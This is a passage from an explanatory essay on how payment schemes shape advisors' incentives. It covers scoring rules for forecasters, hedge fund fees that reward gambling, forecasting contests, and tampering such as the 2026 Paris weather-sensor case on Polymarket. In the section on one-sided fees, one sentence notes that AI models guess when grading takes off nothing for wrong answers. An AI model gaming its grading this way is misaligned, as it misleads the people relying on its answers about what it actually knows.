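Getting him to find something out costs far more. Suppose he starts at 50 per cent, and a day of phone calls would move him to 60 or 40 with equal probability. The calls cut his expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.24, so at €1,000 per unit of score he earns €10 for making them, but they are worth €5,000 to the owner. Without the calls, her expected cost is €50,000 whether or not she stockpiles. With them, she stockpiles at 60 per cent, which costs €50,000, and doesn't at 40 per cent, which costs €40,000 on average, so her expected cost falls to €45,000.

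If the day's work costs the forecaster €200, she has to raise the rate to €20,000 for him to break even. The formula she considered for projects A and B, €20,000 minus €20,000 times the squared gap, uses that rate and never leaves him owing her money. But it pays him an average of €15,200, three times what the information is worth to her, for work that costs him €200. Lowering the fixed part to €5,000 would bring the average down to €200, but he would then owe her €2,200 whenever he said 60 per cent and no tariff came.

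She can do much better by putting all the curvature in one place. Suppose she pays €2,000 if the outcome he said was more likely happens, and nothing otherwise. He expects €1,000 without the calls and €1,200 with them, so making the calls earns him the €200 he needs. No formula with payments between zero and €2,000 could reward the calls more, because changing a probability by ten points changes expected pay by at most a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest payments. Gromb and Martimort's contract for project A has the same shape. Recommending A pays better than advising against it exactly when A's chance of success is above one in three, which was the owner's guess before anyone investigated.

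The drawback of this contract is a coarser forecast. Gneiting and Raftery list the formula as proper but not strictly proper, since a forecaster who believes 60 per cent does equally well by saying 99. The owner can fix that by adding a small Brier payment. It is harder for her to get research from a forecaster who already believes 70 per cent. If the calls would move him to 60 or 80, he will name the tariff as more likely either way, so the contract gives him no reason to make them. The Brier rule would still pay him for making them.

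The owner may also not know what a day of research costs the forecaster, as in Osband's 1989 paper. A high rate then overpays a forecaster whose research costs little, and a low rate gets no work from one whose research costs a lot. She can offer a choice between a large fixed fee with a low rate and a small fixed fee with a high rate. A forecaster who can improve his forecast at low cost has more reason to choose the high rate.

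In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that his 1956 paper was about a weatherman who could run experiments at his own expense. McCarthy had the more ambitious aim of getting the weatherman to run exactly the experiments the client would have run if she had made the decision and faced the same costs as he did. The solution was to sell the weatherman the business and add a fair bet on the weather at the odds everyone started with.

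In the steel example, the owner would pay the forecaster a fixed sum to take over her costs from the tariff. If research saves €5,000, he would then keep that saving, so he would do the research whenever it cost less than that. He could also have to pay anything from zero to €100,000. A side bet that pays him €25,000 if the tariff comes, and costs him €25,000 if it doesn't, halves the range of his possible results. The bet doesn't change his incentive to research and report honestly, because its payout doesn't depend on what he reports.

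McCarthy acknowledged that the scheme fails if the forecaster can't afford the business. He also mentioned that someone called Gleason had found an error in the paper that affected the case of only two possible weathers, and that he himself had lost interest and never understood the problem. The steel example also has two outcomes, but simple arithmetic is enough to check it.

### Risk aversion and the lottery payment

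Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who reports 50 per cent loses 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Reporting closer to 50 per cent therefore makes his pay depend less on the outcome, and a forecaster who dislikes risk will accept somewhat lower expected pay in return. Suppose he has the contract with a maximum of €20,000 and no other income, and values money by its square root, so that four times the pay is only twice as good. He then does best by reporting about 65 per cent when he believes the probability is 70 per cent, and about 83 per cent when he believes it is 90.

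A client who knew exactly how the forecaster valued money could adjust the payments to cancel this out. Since she doesn't, economists have looked for a payment that works for every forecaster. In 2013 Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. If the forecaster states a probability p, he wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't. Because he gets either the prize or nothing, he should want the best overall chance of winning, however he feels about risk, and reporting his belief gives him that chance.

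Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this on students at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants knew the chance that it had picked red, for example eight in ten. They only had to report that number for a chance to win $8. The researchers told all participants that reporting accurately would give them the best chance of winning. Some could also see their chance of winning with each urn for every possible report.

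| What participants could see | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance was 20, 30, 70 or 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning with each urn | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No chances of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw their winning chances but had no calculator were the least truthful. Their false reports were off by 17 points on average and tended towards 50 per cent, though the evidence for this tendency is borderline within that group alone (p = 0.058). The evidence is clearer when groups are compared. On questions where the true chance was not 50 per cent, 28 per cent of all answers in this group shifted towards 50 per cent, compared with 6 per cent among students who were not shown their winning chances. Another group learned their winning chances only from feedback after each round.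 Their rate of false reports started low, at 22 per cent, and rose to 34 per cent over ten rounds.

Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who would misreport, so differences in caution among students do not explain why the lottery failed. Danz and colleagues point instead to the small loss from a false report. A student who knows the chance is 80 per cent wins 84 per cent of the time by reporting 80 and 83 per cent by reporting 70. The lower report reduces his expected winnings by only 8 cents, but it raises his chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36 to 51 per cent. Several students said afterwards that they stayed near the middle because a report of 50 per cent guaranteed a 75 per cent chance of the prize. The calculator helped somewhat, which suggests that part of the problem was combining the two chances.

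The bias can change a study's conclusions. When the same researchers repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women only when participants could not see the payment details.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull towards the middle by reanalysing the original data, without rerunning the experiment. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review other tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. Professionals with thousands of euros at stake might take more care over the arithmetic than students playing for $8. An experimenter can promise that honesty pays best and leave out the payment details. Only one of the 60 students who were not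 given the details asked to see them, but a professional forecaster will read them in the contract.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that honesty pays best assumes that the forecaster's satisfaction rises linearly with his score, as *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) makes explicit. It also assumes that he gains nothing else from what he says. Carvalho and Larson point out that experts with a reputation to protect may stay close to the likely consensus, while those trying to build one may exaggerate whatever they expect the consensus to understate. A prize for the most accurate of many forecasters violates the first assumption, because second place pays nothing. The client also has to see the outcome before she can score the forecast, so she can't use a Brier score this year to pay for a forecast about 2060.

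McCarthy's 1956 paper also assumes that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote this assumption in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and note that most work on scoring rules relies on it. The assumption is reasonable for a steel tariff, unless the forecaster has influence in the trade ministry. It fails for projects A and B, because the owner decides which one to build after she hears the forecasts.

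The proof for the Brier score assumes that the forecaster cannot change the term q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an event with a 50 per cent chance and 0.09 for one with a 90 per cent chance. A forecaster who could raise the chance of a tariff from 50 to 90 per cent, and then honestly report 90, would cut his expected loss by 0.16, sixteen times what he gains from a day of research.

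## Fees and contests that reward taking too much risk

A consultant paid a constant share of the factory's savings would have to pay the owner if the advice raised costs. Few advisors sign such contracts, and many could not pay a large bill. Hedge fund managers, who invest pools of other people's money with few legal restrictions, typically take up to 2 per cent of the fund each year plus 20 per cent of its gains. If the fund loses money, they don't earn the 20 per cent, but they pay nothing towards the loss.

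Suppose a fund starts the year with $100 million and ends it with V million. The manager's share of the gains, in millions, is

$$0.2 \times \max(V-100,\ 0)$$

This is a fifth of what a call option on the fund would pay. A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, in this case the whole fund for $100 million. The holder uses the right only if the fund is worth more than that, so he benefits from big gains but loses no more from a big loss than from a small one.

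Suppose a fund manager takes 20 per cent of any gains and bears none of the losses. An investment that is certain to gain $5 million earns him $1 million. One with an even chance of gaining $40 million or losing $30 million has the same average gain, but on average it earns him $4 million and leaves the investors with $1 million. If the fund's results follow a bell curve centred on zero, his expected share is about 8 per cent of the standard deviation, which is $800,000 if the standard deviation is $10 million and $2.4 million if it is $30 million. Students guess for the same reason when a test takes off no marks for wrong answers, and so do AI models graded that way.

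A client whose advisor is too cautious, like the consultant who recommended the safe plan to the factory owner, might want the fee to encourage a little more risk. But the fee has no built-in limit on how much risk it encourages.

### A fund manager with no skill

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, showed how much a manager with no investing skill can earn from such a fee. In their example, a man named Oz raises $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by at least 10 per cent a year. He then sells options on an event that has a 10 per cent chance of happening by the end of the year, such as the stock market rising above a certain level. Each option sells for its fair price of $100,000 and pays the buyer $1 million if the event happens.

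Oz keeps enough money in reserve to pay every buyer. If he sells c options, he holds the investors' $100 million plus $0.1c million from the sales, and he may owe $c million. These amounts are equal when c is about 111, so he can sell about that many. Nine times in ten the event doesn't happen, he owes nothing, and the fund has grown by 11.1 per cent. If the event happens, the buyers take everything. On average the fund ends the year with 0.9 × $111.1 million, or $100 million, so he has placed a fair bet with the investors' money.

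His 20 per cent of the gain is $2.2 million in a good year. The chance of five good years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and if the fund then closes on schedule, nobody finds out. Foster and Young also count the annual management fee and the interest on the reserve, and estimate that he can expect more than $19 million over the five years. In their *Hedge Fund Wizards* (2007), a version for general readers, Oz spends $1 million of the option money on computer terminals and a few staff so that the fund looks busy if investors visit.

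Investors learn very little about a manager's skill from five good years. Suppose one manager in ten can earn 11.1 per cent every year and the other nine do what Oz does. A manager who has had five good years then has about a 16 per cent chance of being skilled, up from 10 per cent at the start.

Nobody knows how many managers do this. Oz's version is crude, but in 2001 Andrew Lo described how a fund could sell insurance against sharp falls in the stock market, collect premiums in most months and lose a great deal in a crash. Other researchers found that many hedge funds' returns resemble those from selling such insurance. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* cites evidence that a significant number of funds carry this kind of hidden risk. It also points to UBS, which concluded after its mortgage losses that its pay system had not distinguished well between skill and other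 sources of return. Foster and Young acknowledge that the pattern doesn't prove managers choose it deliberately. A manager who wrongly believes he can outsmart the market may hold the same positions as a con artist and lose his investors the same amount.

The general result covers any record a skilled manager might have. Let x be the factor by which he beats a benchmark, such as government bonds, in a given year. A manager with no skill can copy any series of such factors x₁, x₂, …, x_T, none of them below 1, with probability at least

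$$\frac{1}{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T}$$

If the fee can never be negative, his expected fee per dollar of expected return is also at least as high as that of the manager he copies.

The proof uses Oz's trick again. By selling the right number of options at a fair price, the copier multiplies the fund by x with probability 1/x and loses all of it otherwise. Suppose the skilled manager earns a fee φ and turns each dollar into xy, where y is the return on the benchmark. The copier earns φ with probability 1/x, so his expected fee is φ/x, and his investors' expected return is y. Dividing the expected fee by the expected return gives φ/(xy) for both managers, even if the copier doesn't know how the skilled manager made the money.

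A skilled manager earns more in dollars than his imitator, because his fund grows faster on average. In a later draft, Foster and Young consider a manager who starts with $100 million and beats a 5 per cent bond by 10 per cent every year for ten years. He earns over $80 million in fees, while his imitator can expect a little over $40 million.

### Why delays, clawbacks and penalties fail

Many hedge funds already have a high-water mark, so the manager earns his share only when the fund passes its previous peak. This has no effect on Oz, because his fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

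Investors could also make him wait for his bonus until the fund closes. In the ten-year example, the imitator's fund has a 39 per cent chance of surviving. If it does, it will have grown to $352 million and will owe him a bonus of about $43 million. (Foster and Young's draft gives $43 million as the expected bonus, but that figure leaves out the chance of a crash. Including it lowers the average to about $17 million.) He also collects management fees along the way, averaging about $24 million in total. Waiting reduces his income, but he still has plenty of reason to open the fund.

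A clawback lets investors take back earlier bonuses if the fund later loses money. For Oz, this is much like waiting for his bonuses, because he keeps them if the fund never crashes and has to return them if it does.

Requiring the manager to invest in his own fund is no better if he doesn't mind risk, because the bet is fair and $10 million of his own money is still worth $10 million on average. A manager who does mind risk would hesitate, but Foster and Young point out that he could open several funds, ostensibly under different managers, and place an independent bet in each. He could also cancel out his stake by trading privately.

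Penalties give the manager a real share of the losses, but any deposit large enough to keep Oz out also keeps out a skilled manager. Suppose Oz must deposit $20 million and loses it if the fund crashes. Leaving out interest and the management fee, the deposit costs him $2 million on average (0.1 × $20 million). His average fee is also $2 million (0.9 × $2.2 million), so he just breaks even. A skilled manager would never lose the deposit, but he could have earned 11.1 per cent on that $20 million by investing it himself. That is $2.2 million, the same as his fee, so he too only breaks even.

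In the published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) contrast this with performance measures, some of which nobody can manipulate. The difference is probably that a measure can treat losing the whole fund as infinitely bad, as the logarithmic scoring rule does with a confident mistake, but nobody can collect an infinite penalty under a contract.

Foster and Young conclude that delays and clawbacks won't stop the gaming unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies. Disclosure would add process-based pay, or at least process-based selection, to a contract that pays for results. An investor who saw Oz's books in March would know that he had staked the whole fund on one event, without waiting for the outcome. But derivatives can disguise a position as well as create one, and in their earliest draft Foster and Young call it extremely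 challenging to design risk measures that managers cannot get around. For the public, they proposed that funds register as soon as they open, so that failures stay on record, and that managers keep investors informed of how much they could lose.

Investors can also restrict what a manager may hold. *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility* (He and Xiong, 2008) explains such restrictions partly by the fact that a fund's results are weaker evidence of the manager's work when he has more freedom. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* derives the best contract for a manager who works to improve his private information about market prices, and it includes both a performance fee and limits on his portfolio. The drawback of such limits is that a client who lists permitted investments has to assume she knows at least some of the steps that will work, while paying for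 results is most useful when she doesn't know them.

### Making managers compete for each other's deposits

Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, claim that investors can separate skilled managers from imitators after all, even if they see only one year's returns. Their scheme pools the deposits of several managers and divides them according to who did better, whereas Foster and Young's penalties depend on each manager's own record.

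In their example, a skilled manager earns 5 per cent for certain. His imitator earns 5 per cent with a probability of about 95 per cent and loses everything otherwise, so he gains nothing on average. Suppose each manages $100 million for a fee of $500,000 and has to deposit $20 million. At the end of the year, the manager with the lower return hands over a share of his fee and deposit equal to half the difference between their returns. A gap of 10 percentage points therefore costs him 5 per cent of his $20.5 million. If the imitator crashes, he loses more than half of it.

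| Average for each manager | Skilled manager | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Payment from or to the rival | $512,500 | −$512,500 |
| Earnings he gives up on the deposit | −$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Total | $12,500 | −$12,500 |

The skilled manager still gives up more by making a deposit, but now the imitator compensates him for part of it. The imitator expects to lose money, so he stays away. The skilled manager then manages all $200 million and doesn't have to make a deposit, because he has no rival.

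But the scheme works in this example only if the deposit falls in a narrow range, between $19.5 million and $20.5 million. With a smaller deposit the imitator joins in, and with a larger one the skilled manager loses money too. Lagziel and Lehrer say that the investor can set the deposit if she knows the managers' average expected return. But if she thought the two expected returns added up to 6 per cent instead of 5, she would ask for $16.7 million and let the imitator in. They suggest an auction to find the right deposit and leave the details to later research.

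The scheme also compares managers only with one another. If both were imitators, neither could expect to take money from the other, and both would accept the fee. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that no contract based only on returns can separate two managers if one could more than double his fund while the other loses everything, but they reply that investors can make the period short enough that such gains are very unlikely. They also warn that investment markets have never used transferable deposits of this kind, and they present the scheme as possible without recommending it.

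Their result qualifies Foster and Young's conclusion, since comparing managers adds information that one manager's record doesn't contain. But an investor would already have to know a lot about the managers to set the deposit within a couple of per cent, and looking at their positions may be an easier way to learn it.

### Mutual funds that fall behind

Most American mutual funds charge a fixed percentage of the money they manage and take no share of the gains. But savers tend to put money into last year's best performers and are slower to withdraw it from the worst, so a fund's fee income still behaves somewhat like an option. A manager whose fund is behind its rivals in June may have little to lose from a gamble, while a manager in the lead may prefer to protect that position.

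Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks tested this idea in 1996 with the returns of 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They compared how much each fund's returns varied before and after mid-year. Funds that were losing at that point raised their volatility more than those that were winning, and the difference grew over the years as investors paid more attention to performance.

In a 1997 paper, Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison estimated how savers' money responded to the returns of growth funds and growth-and-income funds between 1982 and 1992. They used these estimates to work out which funds would attract more money by taking more risk towards the end of the year, and which by taking less. They then compared the shares that funds held in September and December, and found that funds changed their risk in the direction that would bring in more money.

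The evidence from holdings is stronger, because a fund's returns can become more volatile without any decision by its manager. Jeffrey Busse repeated the first kind of test with daily returns in 2001 and no longer found that losing funds raised their risk more than winning ones. Holdings show what the manager bought, although they still don't reveal why he bought it. (Managers can also try to push up the prices of shares they already own just before the year ends, which is tampering.)

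### What hedge fund investors paid

Hedge fund investors have paid a far larger share of their profits in fees than the rates stated in their contracts. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, examined 5,917 funds from 1995 to 2016, including those that had closed. Hedge funds usually report returns after fees, so the researchers reconstructed the fees from each fund's terms and quarterly returns.

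The funds made a combined profit of $228.2 billion after management fees, and managers received $113.3 billion of it, or 49.6 per cent, in performance fees. The average contract entitled them to 19.0 per cent of gains. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-David and colleagues also counted management fees and found that investors kept 36 cents of every dollar their money earned above a risk-free return.

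Suppose an investor puts money into two funds, and one gains $100 million while the other loses $60 million. She has made $40 million overall, but she owes the first manager a fee of $20 million and the second manager doesn't share her loss, so she pays half of her profit in fees. In the real data, losses also cancelled about 60 per cent of the gains on which managers had earned fees.

Losses in the same fund can have this effect too, even though a high-water mark requires a manager who loses money to recover it before earning another performance fee. Investors often withdraw after a bad period, or the manager closes the fund, and the investors then lose the chance to recover their losses without paying a performance fee. If managers had received 19 per cent of the combined profit, they would have earned about $43 billion, or $70 billion less than they did. Based on figures from Ben-David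 and colleagues, about half of that $70 billion came from fees on profits that the same fund later lost. The other half arose because investors could not set the losses of one fund against the gains of another.

Performance fees were also poorly matched to performance. Funds that lost money over their lifetimes still collected performance fees of about 0.8 per cent of their assets a year. Funds with annual profits of around 4 per cent took about half of those profits in fees, while funds with profits above 8 per cent took a quarter. From 1995 to the end of 2008, the funds in the sample together lost $1.3 billion, while their managers earned nearly $52 billion in performance fees.

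The gap between 19 and 50 per cent shows how valuable the option is, and hence how much a manager could gain by making it more valuable. It doesn't measure how much extra risk managers took because of the fee. Some funds always do badly, so one-sided fees would produce such a gap even if every manager invested honestly. The fees are estimates, although Ben-David and colleagues found similar results under other assumptions and tried to err on the low side.

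Private equity funds, which buy whole companies or lend to them, charge about the same share of profits as hedge funds. Yet in a sample of about 3,000 American funds from the same period, managers received roughly 22 per cent of the profits. Investors in these funds generally commit their money for years, so they can't leave after a loss and miss a later recovery. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi suggest making hedge fund contracts more like these by letting investors claw back earlier fees after a loss, and by offsetting gains and losses across all the funds a firm runs.

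Clawbacks stop a manager from keeping fees on gains that he later loses, which would have saved investors tens of billions of dollars. But they don't show whether a manager who hasn't lost anything yet is skilled.

Longer measurement periods may have other benefits. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2016), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that mutual funds later did better if their individual managers' pay depended explicitly on performance, especially performance measured over longer periods. The pay may have improved results, or good managers may be more willing to accept such contracts. Either way, knowing how managers are paid would help an investor choose a fund.

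### Fees that fall as well as rise

American mutual funds may not charge the general public the one-sided performance fees that hedge funds charge. Since 1971 regulators have required any performance fee to be symmetric around a benchmark such as a stock index. If the fee rises by a certain amount when the fund beats the index by 4 percentage points, it must fall by the same amount when the fund trails by 4. Investors call this a fulcrum fee. Most mutual funds don't charge a performance fee.

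Suppose a fund of $100 million charges a basic fee of $1 million, plus or minus 10 per cent of the difference between its return and the index. A manager who makes a bet that is equally likely to beat or trail the index by 4 points earns either $1.4 million or $600,000. The bet leaves his average fee at $1 million, the same as if he had matched the index.

A fulcrum fee is symmetric only while there is some fee left to cut. If the index is flat and the manager makes Oz's bet, he earns about $2.1 million when the bet succeeds. When the fund collapses, the formula deducts $10 million from a $1 million fee. If he owes the rest, he cannot pay it. If the fee instead stops at zero, he expects to earn $1.9 million from the bet, which gives him a good reason to make it. A fulcrum fee removes the incentive to take moderate extra risks but leaves an incentive to risk everything, so investors have to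 limit what the fund may hold.

Economists disagree about whether investors benefit from tying a manager's fee to a benchmark. Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer argued in 1997 that adding a benchmark to a linear fee does nothing to align the manager's choices with investors' wishes and probably harms investors. Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2022), in *Carrot and Stick*, are more favourable. In their model, the manager has private information and a different appetite for risk from his investors, and a fulcrum fee draws his portfolio towards the benchmark. If investors choose a suitable benchmark, they get nearly the level of risk they want and still benefit from what he knows. For some combinations of manager and investors, they obtain at least 98 per cent of the value of his information.

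In this model the manager doesn't demand extra pay for the risk of trailing the benchmark, because he can hedge it by holding part of the benchmark himself. But a benchmark fixed in advance can't reflect what he learns later, so it distorts his choices a little. The fee is most useful when he and the investors disagree strongly about risk, and least useful when he knows much more than they do.

Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero find that this symmetric fee beats a hedge fund's one-sided fee. They also describe models in which the one-sided fee is better, including one by Sanjiv Das and Rangarajan Sundaram in which good managers can use it to signal their ability. Which fee is better depends on each model's assumptions about what the manager knows and how investors choose funds.

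Evidence from actual funds is also mixed. Edwin Elton, Martin Gruber and Christopher Blake found in 2003 that funds with these fees picked stocks well and charged less than others. But these funds also took more risk and increased it after poor performance, which a symmetric fee should give them no reason to do. One explanation is that managers still wanted to attract new savers, who respond to last year's rankings regardless of how the manager is paid.

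### Contests with one prize

A forecasting contest that pays only the winner can also reward taking extreme risks, even if the organiser ranks entrants with a proper scoring rule.

Suppose ten forecasters in a contest all believe that a steel tariff has a 70 per cent chance of happening. The lowest Brier score wins, and the organiser settles ties by drawing lots. If all ten report 70 per cent, each has a one in ten chance of winning. If one of them reports 100 per cent instead, he wins whenever the tariff happens, so his chance of winning rises to 70 per cent. His expected Brier loss also rises, from 0.21 to 0.30, but the contest has no penalty for that.

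If all ten reported 100 per cent, each would again have one chance in ten of winning, and any of them could raise his chance to 30 per cent by reporting zero. The contest is stable when seven report 100 per cent and three report zero, even though all ten believe the probability is 70 per cent. Each then has one chance in ten of winning, and nobody can improve it by changing his report.

The average of their reports is still 70 per cent, so an organiser who only wants an average might not be harmed. Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues proved in 2013 that, in their model of what forecasters know, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. But Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that other ways of combining forecasts usually beat the simple average in practice and can make good use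 of honest reports. An organiser who wants to hire the winner also needs to know what that person believes.

In 2007, Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler studied two forecasters who each receive a proper score and also value outscoring the other. The forecasters typically report probabilities more extreme than their beliefs, and the temptation to exaggerate grows as they put more weight on rank.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p. He loses s euros per unit of Brier loss and wins a bonus of b euros if he beats his rival. He has no idea what the rival will say, so he treats every report from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, whatever happens with the tariff. If the tariff comes, he wins if his report is higher than the rival's, which has probability p. If it doesn't, he wins with probability 1 − p. His chance of the bonus is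 therefore

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

This is a straight line in p, like the linear scoring rule that rewarded exaggeration. Together with the Brier payment, it makes his best report

$$p = q + \frac{b}{2s}(2q-1)$$

or the nearest extreme if the formula goes beyond 0 or 100 per cent. With a belief of 70 per cent, he reports honestly if there is no bonus, 80 per cent if b is half of s, and 100 per cent if b is one and a half times s. With a belief of 50 per cent he has no reason to lean either way. Lichtendahl and Winkler's forecasters also have to anticipate each other's strategies, which this version leaves out.

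In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. He explained that he had modelled both the games and the forecasts his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The organisers therefore didn't get the best forecasts he could make. Witkowski and colleagues add that contestants who study their rivals have less time to study the events.

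Organisers hold such contests anyway because a big prize attracts attention and a single payment is simpler than hundreds of small ones. Netflix offered $1 million for the best predictions of how its users would rate films, and Witkowski and colleagues doubt that small payments to everyone would have attracted as much publicity. The prize can also be status. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament on world politics, named the top 2 per cent of its participants "superforecasters" and paid for their travel to a conference.

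### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly the best choice for every forecaster. Suppose there is one yes-or-no question and the rivals' reports are fixed. A forecaster's report can then have only four results: he wins in both cases, in neither, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. He can report infinitely many probabilities, so many different reports must have the same result, and the honest one can't always be strictly better than the others.

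Their remedy is to draw the winner in a lottery in which more accurate forecasters have better chances. Each forecaster's chance can't simply be their score divided by everyone's total, because that total depends on what happens and is usually larger when the expected outcome occurs. A point would then add less to the chance of winning when the expected outcome occurs, so forecasters would shift their forecasts towards the less likely outcome.

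Witkowski and colleagues instead use an idea from Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak. They subtract the average of the other forecasters' scores from each forecaster's score. Because a forecaster can't affect the others' scores, the subtraction doesn't change which report is best for him.

For n forecasters, the calculation on one question goes like this. Give each forecaster a score R equal to one minus his Brier loss, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Subtract the average score of his rivals, add 1 and divide by n:

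$$\text{chance of winning}=\frac{1+R-\text{average }R\text{ of the others}}{n}$$

The results are never negative and add up to 1 across all forecasters, so the organiser can use them as each forecaster's chance of winning the prize in a lottery. A higher expected score always gives a forecaster a better chance, and an honest report has the highest expected score.

In the steel contest, if nine forecasters report 70 per cent, the tenth has a 10 per cent chance of winning if he also reports 70 and a 9.1 per cent chance if he reports 100. Under the old rule, the same exaggeration raised his chance from 10 to 70 per cent. As with Hossain and Okui's lottery payment, it makes no difference whether the forecasters dislike risk.

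The lottery rewards honest forecasts, but the best forecaster often loses. Suppose one of ten forecasters knows the answer for certain and the other nine say 50 per cent. He will have the best score but will win the lottery only 12.5 per cent of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that, for two forecasters and one question, and under some technical conditions, no other contest that rewards honest forecasts is better at picking the more accurate forecaster.

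With many questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster gets the prize approaches 100 per cent. But even a forecaster who knew every answer would need more than a thousand questions to have about a 98 per cent chance of winning more lotteries than a given rival who always says 50 per cent.

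This version also requires forecasters to believe that the questions are unrelated. If learning the result of one election would change their forecast for another, this version no longer guarantees honest forecasts.

All these lotteries depend on forecasters caring about small differences in their chances of winning. Reporting 100 instead of 70 per cent lowers the tenth forecaster's chance by less than one percentage point. Contestants might therefore misreport, as the students in Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's lottery experiment did. But those students tended to shade their reports towards the middle, which does less damage than claiming certainty, and the lottery removes the much larger reward for claiming certainty.

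## Advisors who tamper with the result they are paid on

Some advisors can change the outcome they are paid on, or the figure recorded as the result. A forecaster who claims certainty to win a contest still has to wait for the outcome, as does a fund manager who copies Oz.

Suppose an advisor receives a payment W if the result goes his way. By interfering, he can raise the chance of this by Δ, at a cost of c in money and effort. There is also a chance d that somebody catches him, which would cost him F. If he has no scruples and doesn't mind risk, he will interfere when

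$$\Delta W > c + dF$$

The same comparison applies when pay varies gradually with accuracy. At €20,000 per unit of Brier score, the steel forecaster would earn an extra €3,200 on average if he could have the chance of a tariff moved from 50 per cent to either 90 or 10 per cent. If a friend in the trade ministry could arrange either change for less than that, and nobody was likely to find out, the forecaster would gain by asking.

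An advisor paid for accuracy wants the event to become predictable and doesn't care which way it goes. If he is forecasting whether a new product will succeed, making it fail is usually easier than making it succeed, because one person can ruin a launch that depends on many.

Paying him for results gives him no reason to do that. The owner hires a consultant to change her factory's costs, so for him tampering means changing the savings figure without actually saving money, for example by moving an invoice into January. An advisor has no reason to tamper with the event or the figures if a reviewer sets his fee in advance.

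People also call trading on inside information "manipulation", though it changes neither the event nor its measurement. In April 2026 a US Army Special Forces soldier who had helped capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, faced charges of using classified information to place bets. He made more than $400,000, according to The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*. If the charges are true, he may have endangered the operation and taken money from other bettors, but his bets would have made the market's forecast more accurate.

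He placed them on Polymarket, a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents therefore implies a chance of about 30 per cent. A trader who knows better than the current price can expect a profit, which makes this a form of accuracy pay. But the factory owner sets her forecaster's stake, whereas traders choose their own, so someone who plans to tamper can buy contracts until W is large enough to cover the cost, as long as others are willing to sell.

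### A temperature sensor in Paris

Polymarket offers daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris, and until April 2026 it settled them with readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April the temperature there reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. In the evening the reading jumped from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and the humidity reading fell sharply at about the same time, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The jump set the day's highest temperature, as had a similar jump of about 4 degrees on the evening of 6 April.

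One trader staked $119 against a high of 18°C on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the bet was 20 times larger than the trader's usual one and that the trader later deleted the account. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that on 6 April a user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C. Traders bet about $1.4 million on the contracts for the two days, and each day's volume was more than double the typical amount.

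Someone will usually have bet on a freak reading, so the winnings alone are weak evidence of tampering. The physical evidence is stronger. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that the complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and on an analysis of the sensor's data.

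Weather enthusiasts guessed that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. But the cause was unproven when these reports came out, and the police have apparently announced no finding since. Nothing in the reports shows that the winning traders touched the sensor.

If one of them did, the bet was very favourable. The $119 stake paid out about $21,500, so the market price implied a chance of roughly half a per cent. Someone who could heat the sensor and succeed nine times in ten would gain about $19,000 on average, and would need to buy little more than a hairdryer. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek news report, gives the maximum French penalty as seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Leaving prison aside, that fine would deter such a person only if he thought his chance of having to pay it was at least 5 or 6 per cent.

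His calculation also leaves out the harm to others who rely on the readings. Pilots and air traffic controllers use them for take-offs and landings, and some insurance policies pay out automatically based on them. A meteorologist who certifies such policies was among those who noticed the spikes and reported them to Météo-France.

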